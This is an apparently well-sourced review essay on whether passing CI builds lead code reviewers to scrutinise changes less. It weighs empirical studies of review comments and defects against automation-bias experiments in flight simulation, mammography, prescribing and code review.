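| Total | 85 | 23 (27%) | 15 | 9 (60%) |

People comment on failing changes more than twice as often as on passing ones, even though the build results don't influence the commenters. Researchers can reduce the effect of differences between the changes by comparing ones of similar size by authors with similar experience. They can't remove it, because a one-line change to how discounts combine can be much harder to review than 300 lines of translated text.

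Failures also prompt comments, such as questions about the error message, suggested fixes, or explanations that the test has been unreliable for weeks. These comments make passing changes look less discussed, but they don't show that reviewers look harder for other faults when a build fails. A reviewer might instead spend all her time on the broken test.

Build results are noisy too, since developers often rerun failed builds hoping they will pass. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that this happened in 55 percent of the reviews with a failed build in four projects of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. In 42 percent of the cases where developers reran the checks on a version of a change, the final result was a pass, with no change to the code. Some versions that a dataset labels as passing are therefore identical to ones that failed earlier,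 which will tend to blur any real difference in how people review passing and failing versions. Reruns also add to the review discussion, because OpenStack developers request them by posting a comment with the word "recheck".

Since these influences work in both directions, the nearly equal shares of passed and failed builds with comments don't show that reviewers ignore the result. Waiting could have hidden a drop in attention to passing changes, or there may have been no drop and the extra discussion of failures offset the effect of waiting.

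Comparing versions of the same pull request would control for how hard the change is, because the author and the task stay the same. But passing versions usually come later than failing ones. By then, reviewers may have already made their main points and the author may have addressed them, so reviewers would have less to add even if the build result didn't affect how closely they read.

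## Is less discussion the same as less scrutiny?

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less scrutiny. It depends on which comments reviewers have stopped writing. *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (Soares, da Costa and Kulesza, 2023) summarises Cassee and colleagues' results as a fall in both general discussion and comments that led to code changes. But failing tests may now make some of the comments that led to code changes unnecessary.

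### Three explanations for fewer comments

If the cause is substitution, only the comments that the checks make unnecessary will disappear. At the coupon shop, the reviewer would stop mentioning broken checkout pages or bad indentation but would ask about combined coupons as often as before. She would find fewer faults in total, because the tests catch some before she opens the change, but just as many of those the tests miss. Fewer faults would escape, since the tests run on every push.

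Reviewers might instead spend the time they save on matters that checks can't assess. Comments about broken pages would still disappear, but questions about design, requirements and untested cases would become more common. Reviewers would find more of the faults that tests miss, so even fewer would get past review.

With crowding out, comments about untested cases also become rarer. The reviewer stops asking about two coupons and finds fewer of the faults that the tests miss, so more of them escape.

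The total number of escaped defects can still fall, however. Suppose the shop's developers submit changes with 60 faults in a year, of which the tests can catch 40. Without CI, reviewers catch half of each kind. With CI, the tests catch all 40 of the faults they can detect, and reviewers have only the other 20 to find:

| | Faults the tests can't detect: caught by reviewers | All faults that escape |
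|---|---|---|
| No CI | 10 of 20 | 30 |
| CI, substitution | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| CI, shift of attention | 15 of 20 | 5 |
| CI, crowding out | 5 of 20 | 15 |

Even with crowding out, half as many faults escape as before, so the shop is better off with CI and its bug tracker shows an improvement. But its reviewers have become worse at finding the faults that only they can find, and a researcher would notice this only by counting those faults separately.

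All three can happen in the same review. A reviewer might stop testing the checkout by hand, think harder about function names and trust the arithmetic without checking it.

If CI replaced human review on a large scale, projects that use CI should have less review than projects that don't. Khatami and Zaidman compared the two practices across popular Java projects, measuring review by the number of comments and reviews on recent pull requests relative to the lines changed. They found no correlation distinguishable from zero until they removed 106 outlying projects, after which review had a very weak positive correlation with CI use (0.10). This counts against large-scale replacement, but it is little help in judging whether CI makes reviewers less careful than they would otherwise be, because teams that care about quality will tend to invest in both CI and review.

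### What developers say

For *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues surveyed 450 contributors to 73 open-source projects and sorted their answers by theme. In 335 of the 578 quotes about CI and code review (58 percent), contributors said that CI influences review. In 87 (15 percent) they said that it doesn't, and in 156 they took no clear position. One person could supply several quotes, so these percentages are not shares of developers.

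The most common theme was automation, with 139 quotes. In another 51, respondents described CI as a filter that spares reviewers from reading broken changes, and one respondent's team doesn't begin a review until the checks pass. Respondents mentioned higher confidence in 43 quotes and better focus in 25.

Two of the respondents described a change of focus, but in different directions. One said that style checkers had taken over comments about formatting, which left more time for architecture and logic. This is a good division of labour, because a style checker applies its rules to every line but can't answer questions about architecture or logic. A reviewer who stops looking for misplaced spaces therefore misses almost nothing.

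The other respondent said reviews take less time "because you are more confident the PR works", and that reviewers concentrate more on code quality than on checking the logic. These reviewers rely on tests to check the logic, but tests check it only for the cases they include. The two-coupon fault is a logic error, like most of the defects in the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted. A reviewer who shifts attention from logic to code quality may be looking less for the kind of defect that reviewers find most often.

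Whether this is a good trade depends on the tests. Khatami and Zaidman were able to measure branch coverage, the share of a program's possible decision outcomes that its tests exercise, in 310 of their Java projects. The median was about 43 percent, and only 13 percent of the projects reached 80 percent or more. In some projects the figure covers only part of the code, and developers may test new changes better than old code. Still, in a typical project of this kind, the tests leave more than half of the possible outcomes untried, so when a reviewer relies on them to check the logic, part of it goes unchecked. In a project with thorough tests, they could mostly replace the reviewer's own check of the logic.

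The survey can't show how often reviewers do this, because it records what people believe about their reviews. Someone who says he focuses less on logic may still read every line of it. Other respondents described different habits. One summarised his project's process as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge." Another thought CI had little effect on review speed, since reviewers get only "one bit of information" from it and are expected to read the code carefully whatever the result.

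### How reviewers treat test code

Tests are code that someone has to review, and CI is bad at detecting faults in them. A test that calculates the price of a basket but never compares it with the correct price will pass whatever the result. A fall in attention to test code would therefore be more worrying than a fall in comments generally.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers six large GitHub projects, including the data analysis library Pandas and the code editor VSCode. It replicates a 2018 study by Spadini and colleagues of three projects on Gerrit, a review platform where every change needs a review before it enters the main code. That study found that test files are as prone to defects as other files but receive less discussion.

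Sun and colleagues classified 770 comments on test files by topic. The main differences from the Gerrit study were:

| Topic of comment | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to the test code | 35% | 54.8% |
| Questions about what the code does or why | 32% | 20.4% |
| Defects | 9% | 5.5% |

They conclude that reviewers on GitHub concentrate on superficial improvements and pay less attention to finding defects. But the improvements category is broader than "superficial" suggests, because it includes gaps in test coverage as well as naming and indentation. If the coupon shop's reviewer asked for a test with two coupons, her comment would count as an improvement, even though it could be the most valuable one in the review.

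The difference between the platforms also isn't evidence about automation. Gerrit requires review, while many GitHub projects let developers merge without it. The studies cover different projects, eight years apart. Different people classified the comments, and Spadini and colleagues had not published a codebook for others to follow. This could matter a good deal, since Sun and colleagues' two coders agreed on only 50.7 percent of a trial set in their first round and 77 percent after six. At least one of the Gerrit projects, OpenStack, also had automated checks.

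Comparing the same projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions better isolates the effect of automation. Half of the 770 comments came from the year before adoption and half from the year after, and the mix of topics did not differ significantly between the two periods (p = 0.184).

Defect comments did become rarer. Two thirds of them, or about 28, came from before adoption, and about 14 came after. With numbers this small and six topics to compare, the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues count a comment as being about a defect if it warns either that a test may fail when it runs or that it may give a false result. CI reports failing tests by itself, so a reviewer who stops predicting them is letting CI substitute for that work. But CI can't detect a test that passes when it should fail, so fewer comments about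 those would point to crowding out.

Sun and colleagues drew the same number of comments from each period, so their sample can show a change in the mix of topics but not in how many comments reviewers wrote. If reviewers wrote half as many comments on every topic, the percentages would stay the same. If comments about design fell more slowly than comments on other topics, their share would rise even though reviewers wrote fewer of them.

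Sun and colleagues measured the volume of discussion by the monthly share of changed test files that received any comment and the monthly number of comments per changed test file. Both measures dropped immediately when Pandas and Spark, a system for processing large datasets, adopted GitHub Actions, and in Spark they kept falling. In three of the other projects, the typical figure was at or near zero both before and after adoption, so it could hardly fall.

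Sun and colleagues call the change in Pandas and Spark a "substitution effect", but it may be closer to crowding out, because running a test doesn't replace reading it. This is some of the most direct evidence of crowding out in project records, but it is limited. It comes from two projects without a control group, and both adopted GitHub Actions in the second half of 2019, so the pandemic began within a year of adoption. A new style checker could also have removed many trivial comments on test files. Sun and colleagues chose projects with well-established testing, so some of the projects may already have been running checks on another service.

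Sun and colleagues found little change in their other measures. Reviewers left their first comment on a test file in 25.4 percent of pull requests before adoption and 26 percent after. Across the six projects, the likelihood of test files receiving comments, relative to other files, did not clearly change. A shift away from test files appeared only when the researchers left out VSCode, where just 236 of almost 25,000 comments concerned tests. They had a reason to treat VSCode as unusual, but they excluded it after seeing that it differed from the rest, which makes the result less convincing.

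### Did more bugs escape?

If reviewers were missing many more faults after their projects adopted CI, users might notice. In *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues (2015) compared 246 projects in the year before and the year after they adopted Travis CI, controlling for age, size and popularity, among other factors. They report in the abstract that teams could integrate more outside contributions "without an observable diminishment in code quality". Both parts of this claim need qualifying.

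Projects merged 20.5 percent more pull requests from core developers, but the estimated increase for outside contributors was about 9 percent and not statistically significant. Projects rejected about 21 percent fewer outside pull requests, according to the model's coefficient (the paper gives 26 percent). Vasilescu and colleagues suggest that outsiders used the test results to fix their changes, but more lenient reviewing could also explain the drop in rejections.

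The evidence on quality comes from the 42 projects that labelled their bug reports consistently. After these projects adopted CI, core developers reported 48 percent more bugs, while the number reported by everyone else did not change significantly. Vasilescu and colleagues infer that CI helps developers discover bugs and does not harm quality for users.

The estimated 18 percent increase in users' reports is too imprecise to be very reassuring. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 76 percent, so escaped defects may have risen substantially or fallen. The increase in core developers' reports is also ambiguous. They may have become better at finding bugs, or there may have been more bugs to find, especially as they were merging more changes. Many of the bugs they reported had probably already reached the main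 code, which would make those escaped defects too.

Vasilescu and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn that it can't show what CI caused, because projects may have adopted CI when interest was growing or because they already cared about quality. Even a precise estimate of no change wouldn't rule out a drop in reviewer scrutiny, since the tests could be catching enough faults to make up for the ones reviewers have started to miss.

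### Do less-discussed changes have more defects?

Another approach is to check whether code that gets less review later has more defects. If it does, a fall in discussion is a bad sign whatever caused it. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) cites an influential finding by McIntosh and colleagues that components often reviewed with little participation had more defects after release. Davila and Nunes describe a study with a similar finding, in which files that later proved defective had been reviewed by fewer people and read faster.

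Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated McIntosh and colleagues' analysis in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, and the result did not hold up well. They used the original data on Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and added new data on Google's Chrome browser. For one release of Qt, a model with review measures such as length of discussion and number of rushed reviews explained 62 percent of the variation in defects between components, compared with 61 percent without those measures. For the next release, the figures were 66 and 64 percent. Length of discussion was associated with defects in Qt but not in Chrome. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their findings with McIntosh, who did not expect review measures to explain more than traditional ones such as a component's size.

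Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the measures depend on one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion were more common in files with many past defects, and those files went on to have more. A lack of discussion could therefore be a sign that a file is prone to defects without causing them.

This doesn't show that review is useless. If reviewers have neglected a file for years, its past defects may partly be the result, and a model that controls for past defects will understate the harm of that neglect. But nobody can convert a fall in comments into an expected number of extra bugs. If a project loses one comment per pull request, the missing comments might have made no difference, or they might have included the question about two coupons.

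Soares and colleagues tried to separate the ways CI might affect bugs. They drew a diagram of causes and effects based on earlier research, then tested it on 74 projects with CI and 74 without. Unlike the comment studies, theirs had a comparison group, though its CI projects were more popular and active than the others. The number of bug reports did not differ significantly between the groups.

They conclude that CI affects quality both directly and through communication, and that communication improves quality. If CI also reduces discussion, that could offset some of its direct benefit. But the tests they used to check their diagram can't measure this offset, because they detect only whether two things are related, not how strongly or in which direction. Five of the ten relationships they tested also didn't match the data, so they revised the diagram to fit.

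The original diagram included a route much like crowding out, in which CI makes developers overconfident and their overconfidence leads to more bugs. Soares and colleagues could not measure this overconfidence because a project's records don't show how confident developers felt.

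## What has research on automation bias found about all-clear signals?

Experiments in aviation and medicine have compared how many problems people miss when a machine fails to point them out with how many they miss when they work without the machine. Project records can't show this difference. In the main experiments, people missed more with the machine, even when they knew it was imperfect.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's signal instead of one's own search. It is closely related to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. In a widely cited review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat the two as overlapping and explain both mainly by where people direct their attention.

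Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert, as the coupon shop's reviewer would if she made the author rewrite safe code because a scanner reported a vulnerability that wasn't there. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as she would if she approved the two-coupon fault because no check had failed. Evidence about missing warnings is therefore more relevant to passing checks than evidence about false alarms.

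### Missing warnings in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes its design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

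The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 percent). Pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing, so a miss means the student did not react at all.

The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83 correct responses on average and students without it gave 72. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 with the aid and 83.7 without it. Similarly, a project can benefit from its tests overall even if they lead reviewers to check less themselves.

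In six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six, so they made even more errors of commission than of omission.

Participants relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated how many events it announced. On average they guessed 81 percent, but the actual figure was 94 percent. A reviewer who knows that tests are incomplete might therefore still rely on them too much.

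### Cancers that the software missed

Reading a mammogram is more like reviewing code than watching gauges is, because the image stays in front of the reader until she decides. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 readers from British screening centres which of 60 women they would recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer. The readers also saw the output of CAD software, which marks suspicious areas. The researchers had picked cases on which the software did badly. Among the 30 cancer cases, the software marked nothing in 9 and only the wrong places in 11.

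The readers recalled so few of these women that the researchers wondered whether the cancers were just too hard to see. They showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software's output:

| What the software marked | Cancers recalled with CAD | Cancers recalled without CAD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right place | 81% | 90% | 9 |
| Only wrong places | 53% | 66% | 13 |
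| Nothing | 21% | 46% | 25 |

The gap between readers with and without CAD is widest for cancers where the software marked nothing. But the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with CAD also recalled slightly fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which may be due to chance or to a greater reluctance to recall anyone. If this smaller gap reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks account for the remaining 16 points of the wider gap.

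Experienced readers who examined the films afterwards judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on them. Without those six, readers recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54 percent without it, and the part of the gap that the missing marks would explain shrinks to 12 points, which is still large. The readers with CAD are unlikely to have done worse because they were less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without CAD.

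In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent (about ten) alone and 39 percent (five or six) with the AI.

All ten readers worked without the AI first, so something besides the AI may have changed between the two rounds. The readers also became less likely to recall healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 21 percent of these women without the AI and 39 percent with it, which simply following the AI would not explain. They may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, or they may have treated a low suspicion score, displayed with each of the AI's marks, as a partial all-clear. AuntMinnie's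 *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the AI's scores ranged from 10 to 35 percent. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI.

The effect also occurs with text. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns about errors in prescriptions, which can look normal on the screen, as bugs in code can. When the software gave no alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than in a control condition without it. When it worked correctly, it reduced errors by 58.8 percent.

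AI support can still improve average accuracy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. Alberdi et al. and Taib et al. deliberately included many cancers that the software missed, so their overall figures can't show whether the software helps in a normal clinic.

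### Does expertise protect people?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists with different amounts of experience respond to wrong suggestions. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each image came with a rating that they believed an AI had produced. The first ten supplied ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

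When the suggested rating was correct or wrong, the radiologists gave the right rating this often:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The review warns against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. The figures also compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones, rather than with no suggestion, so part of the drop comes from losing correct help and only part from being misled.

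Experts may find false alarms easier to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way.

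The ten screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study were experienced too, yet they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. A likely reason is that a false alarm directs an expert to a particular spot, where she can use her knowledge to dismiss it. Without an alarm, her knowledge helps only if she keeps searching. The same could be true of a senior developer, who can quickly dismiss a silly style warning but has no such prompt to think about a second coupon.

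### An explicit all-clear

Most of these machines gave no warning, whereas a green mark is an explicit message. Patterson and Kunar (2024) compared silence with explicit messages in *The message matters*. They asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms. Thirty of the images contained a cancer, and the software flagged 20 of those 30. When an image had no flag, about half of the participants saw no message, and the others saw either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

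Participants generally missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. When every image carried a message, this difference was larger and participants missed more cancers overall. The all-clear was correct on 180 of the 190 images that carried it, so participants had a fair reason to trust it.

This tentatively suggests that an explicit all-clear makes people miss more than the absence of a warning does. Everyone in the experiment used the software, so it can't show how many cancers the participants would have found alone. The group that saw either "Cancer Likely" or no message missed more of the flagged cancers, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

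### Why people miss more

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do, because they take attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The students in the flight simulator had a demanding joystick task, which fits this explanation. But students with the aid steered no better than those without it and reported as much effort. If the aid freed some of their attention, they didn't visibly use it elsewhere. In the prescribing experiment, people missed more errors at every level of task complexity, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation.

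Eye tracking offers some direct evidence about attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists in the 150-woman study spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Taib and colleagues' readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second on cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed the cancers because they searched less. However, the 6 percent drop in fixations per second seems small compared with the drop in the share of cancers found, from 71 to 39 percent.

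Part of the effect may therefore come after the search. Alberdi and colleagues had reason to believe that some readers noticed an abnormality, saw that the software had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a similar result from one experiment, in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. In the same way, the coupon shop's reviewer could read the code carefully, think of the case with two coupons, and still approve the fault because she assumed that a test must cover it.

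People also learn to rely on a signal that is usually right. Alberdi and colleagues' readers had first used the software in a trial where each set of 60 cases included 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases but only one or two unmarked cancers, so an unmarked case was probably healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, but the readers got no feedback that would have shown them this. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire about the new set. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

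A third mechanism is shared responsibility, where people make less effort because someone or something else is also monitoring. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (0.66). These correlations can't show whether the feeling caused the errors, because the students answered the questionnaire after the task and may have been explaining what they had done.

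Adding a second person did not significantly reduce the number of missed events either. Skitka had 48 students do the task alone and 48 pairs do it together, and the average across both groups was 1.85 misses out of six unannounced events. If two people had watched independently, each missing events at that rate, both would have missed the same event only about a tenth of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. But the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so each pair had less than two people's full attention.

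### What reduced the errors?

The same experiment tested training. Some students learned that people tend to make errors of omission and commission with automated aids, and learned how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they did not miss significantly fewer of the unannounced events. Simply telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations had no clear effect on either kind of error.

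Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, but this did not help. The reminder could hardly have prevented errors of omission, because it did not appear when the aid missed an event and made no recommendation.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation bias*, a simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may have changed less for the pilots because their job already makes them answerable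 for mistakes. Some of the pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had never appeared, so people's own accounts of what they checked are not reliable.

Information about failures seems to help. According to Patterson and Kunar, earlier research found that people searched more thoroughly when they heard that the software was less accurate. More doubt can reduce the effect without removing it, so this fits with the flight simulator result, where the students already doubted the aid and still missed events.

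Studies conflict on whether it helps people to examine an image before seeing the software's output. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched the image first missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that order made little difference in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct judgment to match it in 33.9 percent. Alberdi and colleagues also told their readers to look at the films before the software's output, but this did not prevent the large drop in cancers found.

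Explanations had a clearer effect in the same experiment. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 percent when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its recommendation. An all-clear is harder to explain this way because there may be no suspicious area to highlight.

### How far does this apply to code review?

The flight simulator probably exaggerates the risk in code review. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away lost the chance to react. The coupon code stays on the page, and the reviewer can read it twice, run it or ask the author a question. The students also had to steer the whole time, while a reviewer can usually choose when to read.

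People don't always use the time they have. Mammogram readers can also take as long as their workload allows, yet AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds per case. A code reviewer with a long queue may likewise look only briefly at a small change that has passed its checks.

The size of the effect also depends on how many faults people would find without help. Students without the aid noticed 97 percent of the six events, so the aid could lower detection a lot. A reviewer may think of two coupons less often than that. If she would do so in one review out of five, a green mark can prevent at most that one catch.

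Another difference is that the machine and the person in these experiments did the same job. CAD software and readers both look for cancers. The closest equivalent in code review is a reviewer who leaves the logic to the tests, as one developer described in the survey by Bernardo and colleagues. The experiments provide much weaker support for the idea that passing tests make reviewers neglect design or readability, because few people expect a test suite to judge those.

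Knowing that tests are incomplete may not be enough to protect a reviewer, since the students and the mammogram readers had also heard that their machines made mistakes. She is better protected if she knows where the gaps are. She can open the tests and see that none of them uses two coupons, whereas a radiologist cannot inspect an AI system to find out which cancers it will miss. But she has this advantage only if she reads the tests, and Sun and colleagues found that test files in several large projects attract little or no discussion.

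Code review has all the conditions for learned reliance. Most builds in Rahman and Roy's data passed, and most passing changes presumably work. When one doesn't, another developer may find the fault months later, so the reviewer who approved the change may never learn that she missed it. She is in a similar position to the readers who thought the software had become more useful when it was missing twice as large a share of the cancers.

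Researchers also plant far more machine errors than most people meet at work, so it would be wrong to convert their percentages into a number of extra bugs. But the risk per faulty change isn't necessarily smaller in practice. Patterson and Kunar cite many experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare. If serious faults are rare among passing changes, reviewers could miss a larger share of them for that reason alone, and a green mark would add to the problem.

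These experiments make it plausible that crowding out happens in code review, particularly for logic errors in cases the tests don't cover. They can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because none of the participants had to work out what code would do with an untested input.

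## What do experiments show about cues placed in front of code reviewers?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether a CI pass changes how many faults reviewers notice. Researchers could test this simply by giving two groups of developers the same faulty change, such as the coupon code, showing a green mark to only one group, and counting how many people in each group notice the fault. When Davila and Nunes surveyed research on code review in 2021, they found only two studies of how it interacts with CI, and both analysed build records. Rahman and colleagues later asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, several kinds of change written by a human or generated by AI. But every change in the question had passed CI, so we can't tell from the answers what difference a pass makes.

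Researchers have tested other cues, including a quality score, a machine-written review, the order of files and labels about the author. How far the results apply to a green mark depends partly on what they measured. A cue can improve a reviewer's opinion of the code without changing where she looks, whether she approves the change or which faults she finds.

### An invented quality score

The cue most like a green mark was a made-up "understandability" score. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 students three short Java methods, each with a score from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group saw a 4 and the other an 8 for the same code. When the students rated the code themselves, their ratings moved strongly towards the score they had seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have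 just seen. The groups differed by 1.29 standard deviations (d = −1.29), according to a follow-up by Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means about nine in ten students who saw the 8 rated the code as harder than the average rating among those who saw the 4.

The students also had to work out what the code would do, as a careful reviewer of the coupon change would. For each method, they received five inputs and wrote down both the result described in the documentation and the result the code would actually return. They knew the code might contain bugs. The score had no detectable effect on how long they took or how many answers they got right.

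If a green mark works in the same way, the shop's reviewer might have a higher opinion of the coupon code but still notice the negative price once she works through an example with two coupons. With crowding out, she never thinks of trying two coupons, or thinks of it but doesn't bother to check. The experiment couldn't detect either, because it gave the students the inputs. It was also small. With about 21 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

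Everyone in the first experiment saw a score, so that experiment can't show whether the good score lowered the ratings or the bad one raised them. The follow-up added a group without a score. Its 256 participants, 50 of them professionals, read a description of the task before they saw the code. For two of the three groups, the description mentioned that an expert system had rated the code's difficulty, with one group reading a score of 3 out of 10 and the other a score of 8. Participants who read that the code was hard rated it harder than both other groups did, among students and professionals alike.

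A green mark is a favorable cue, however, so the more relevant comparison would be between the easy rating and no rating, which the headline result doesn't cover. The follow-up also measured only opinions, since the description told participants that the code had no bugs and their only task was to rate it.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labelled each author a "Level 1 Engineer" or a "Principal Engineer". Reviewers rated the same code slightly higher on quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a principal engineer, but the job title had no detectable effect on how many comments they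 left.

The researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, so this result doesn't show that the engineers searched equally hard under both titles. Some engineers at first left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

### A machine-written review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did count the faults that reviewers found, which makes their experiment especially useful for judging crowding out. They planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic errors, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all of them professionals, wrote 72 reviews.

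In a third of these reviews, the developer worked without help. In another third, the developer started from a review written by ChatGPT with GPT-4. In the final third, the developer started from a review that mentioned every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

| | No machine review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
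|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on (24 reviews together) | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review made the final reviews longer but did not raise the share of planted issues they contained. Many of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

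The reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. Each covered about as many lines as a reviewer without help, but the lines they covered overlapped more. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's list raised three such issues.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the list biased the reviewers, who added hardly any planted issues to those it already contained. The list seems to have replaced some of the reviewers' own searching, but how much depends on which issues ChatGPT found. Its reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average. If reviewers searching as well as they did without help would have found half of the remaining 58 percent, the total would have been 71 percent, and the actual 50 percent would be a large drop. But if ChatGPT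 found only easy issues that the reviewers would have spotted anyway, they would have reached 50 percent without searching any less.

The estimate is also imprecise. In the regression, ChatGPT's review made almost no difference to the odds that a reviewer reported a given planted issue, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving those odds to doubling them.

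The results with the complete review fit less well with crowding out. Reviewers who started from it kept essentially all of its issues, four on average, and added about 5.6 of their own. Unaided reviewers found about two planted issues and a similar number of others, about 5.7. The list covered every planted fault and reviewers believed it was automatic, but it did not obviously stop them from looking for more. It also did not save time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

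A list of problems also differs from a green mark in that it directs the reviewer to particular lines. The lines it leaves out are more comparable to code with a green mark, since a reviewer may assume they are fine. The experiment makes it plausible that reviewers neglect such lines, but it can't show how they respond to passing tests, because every program came with tests of its basic functions in all three conditions.

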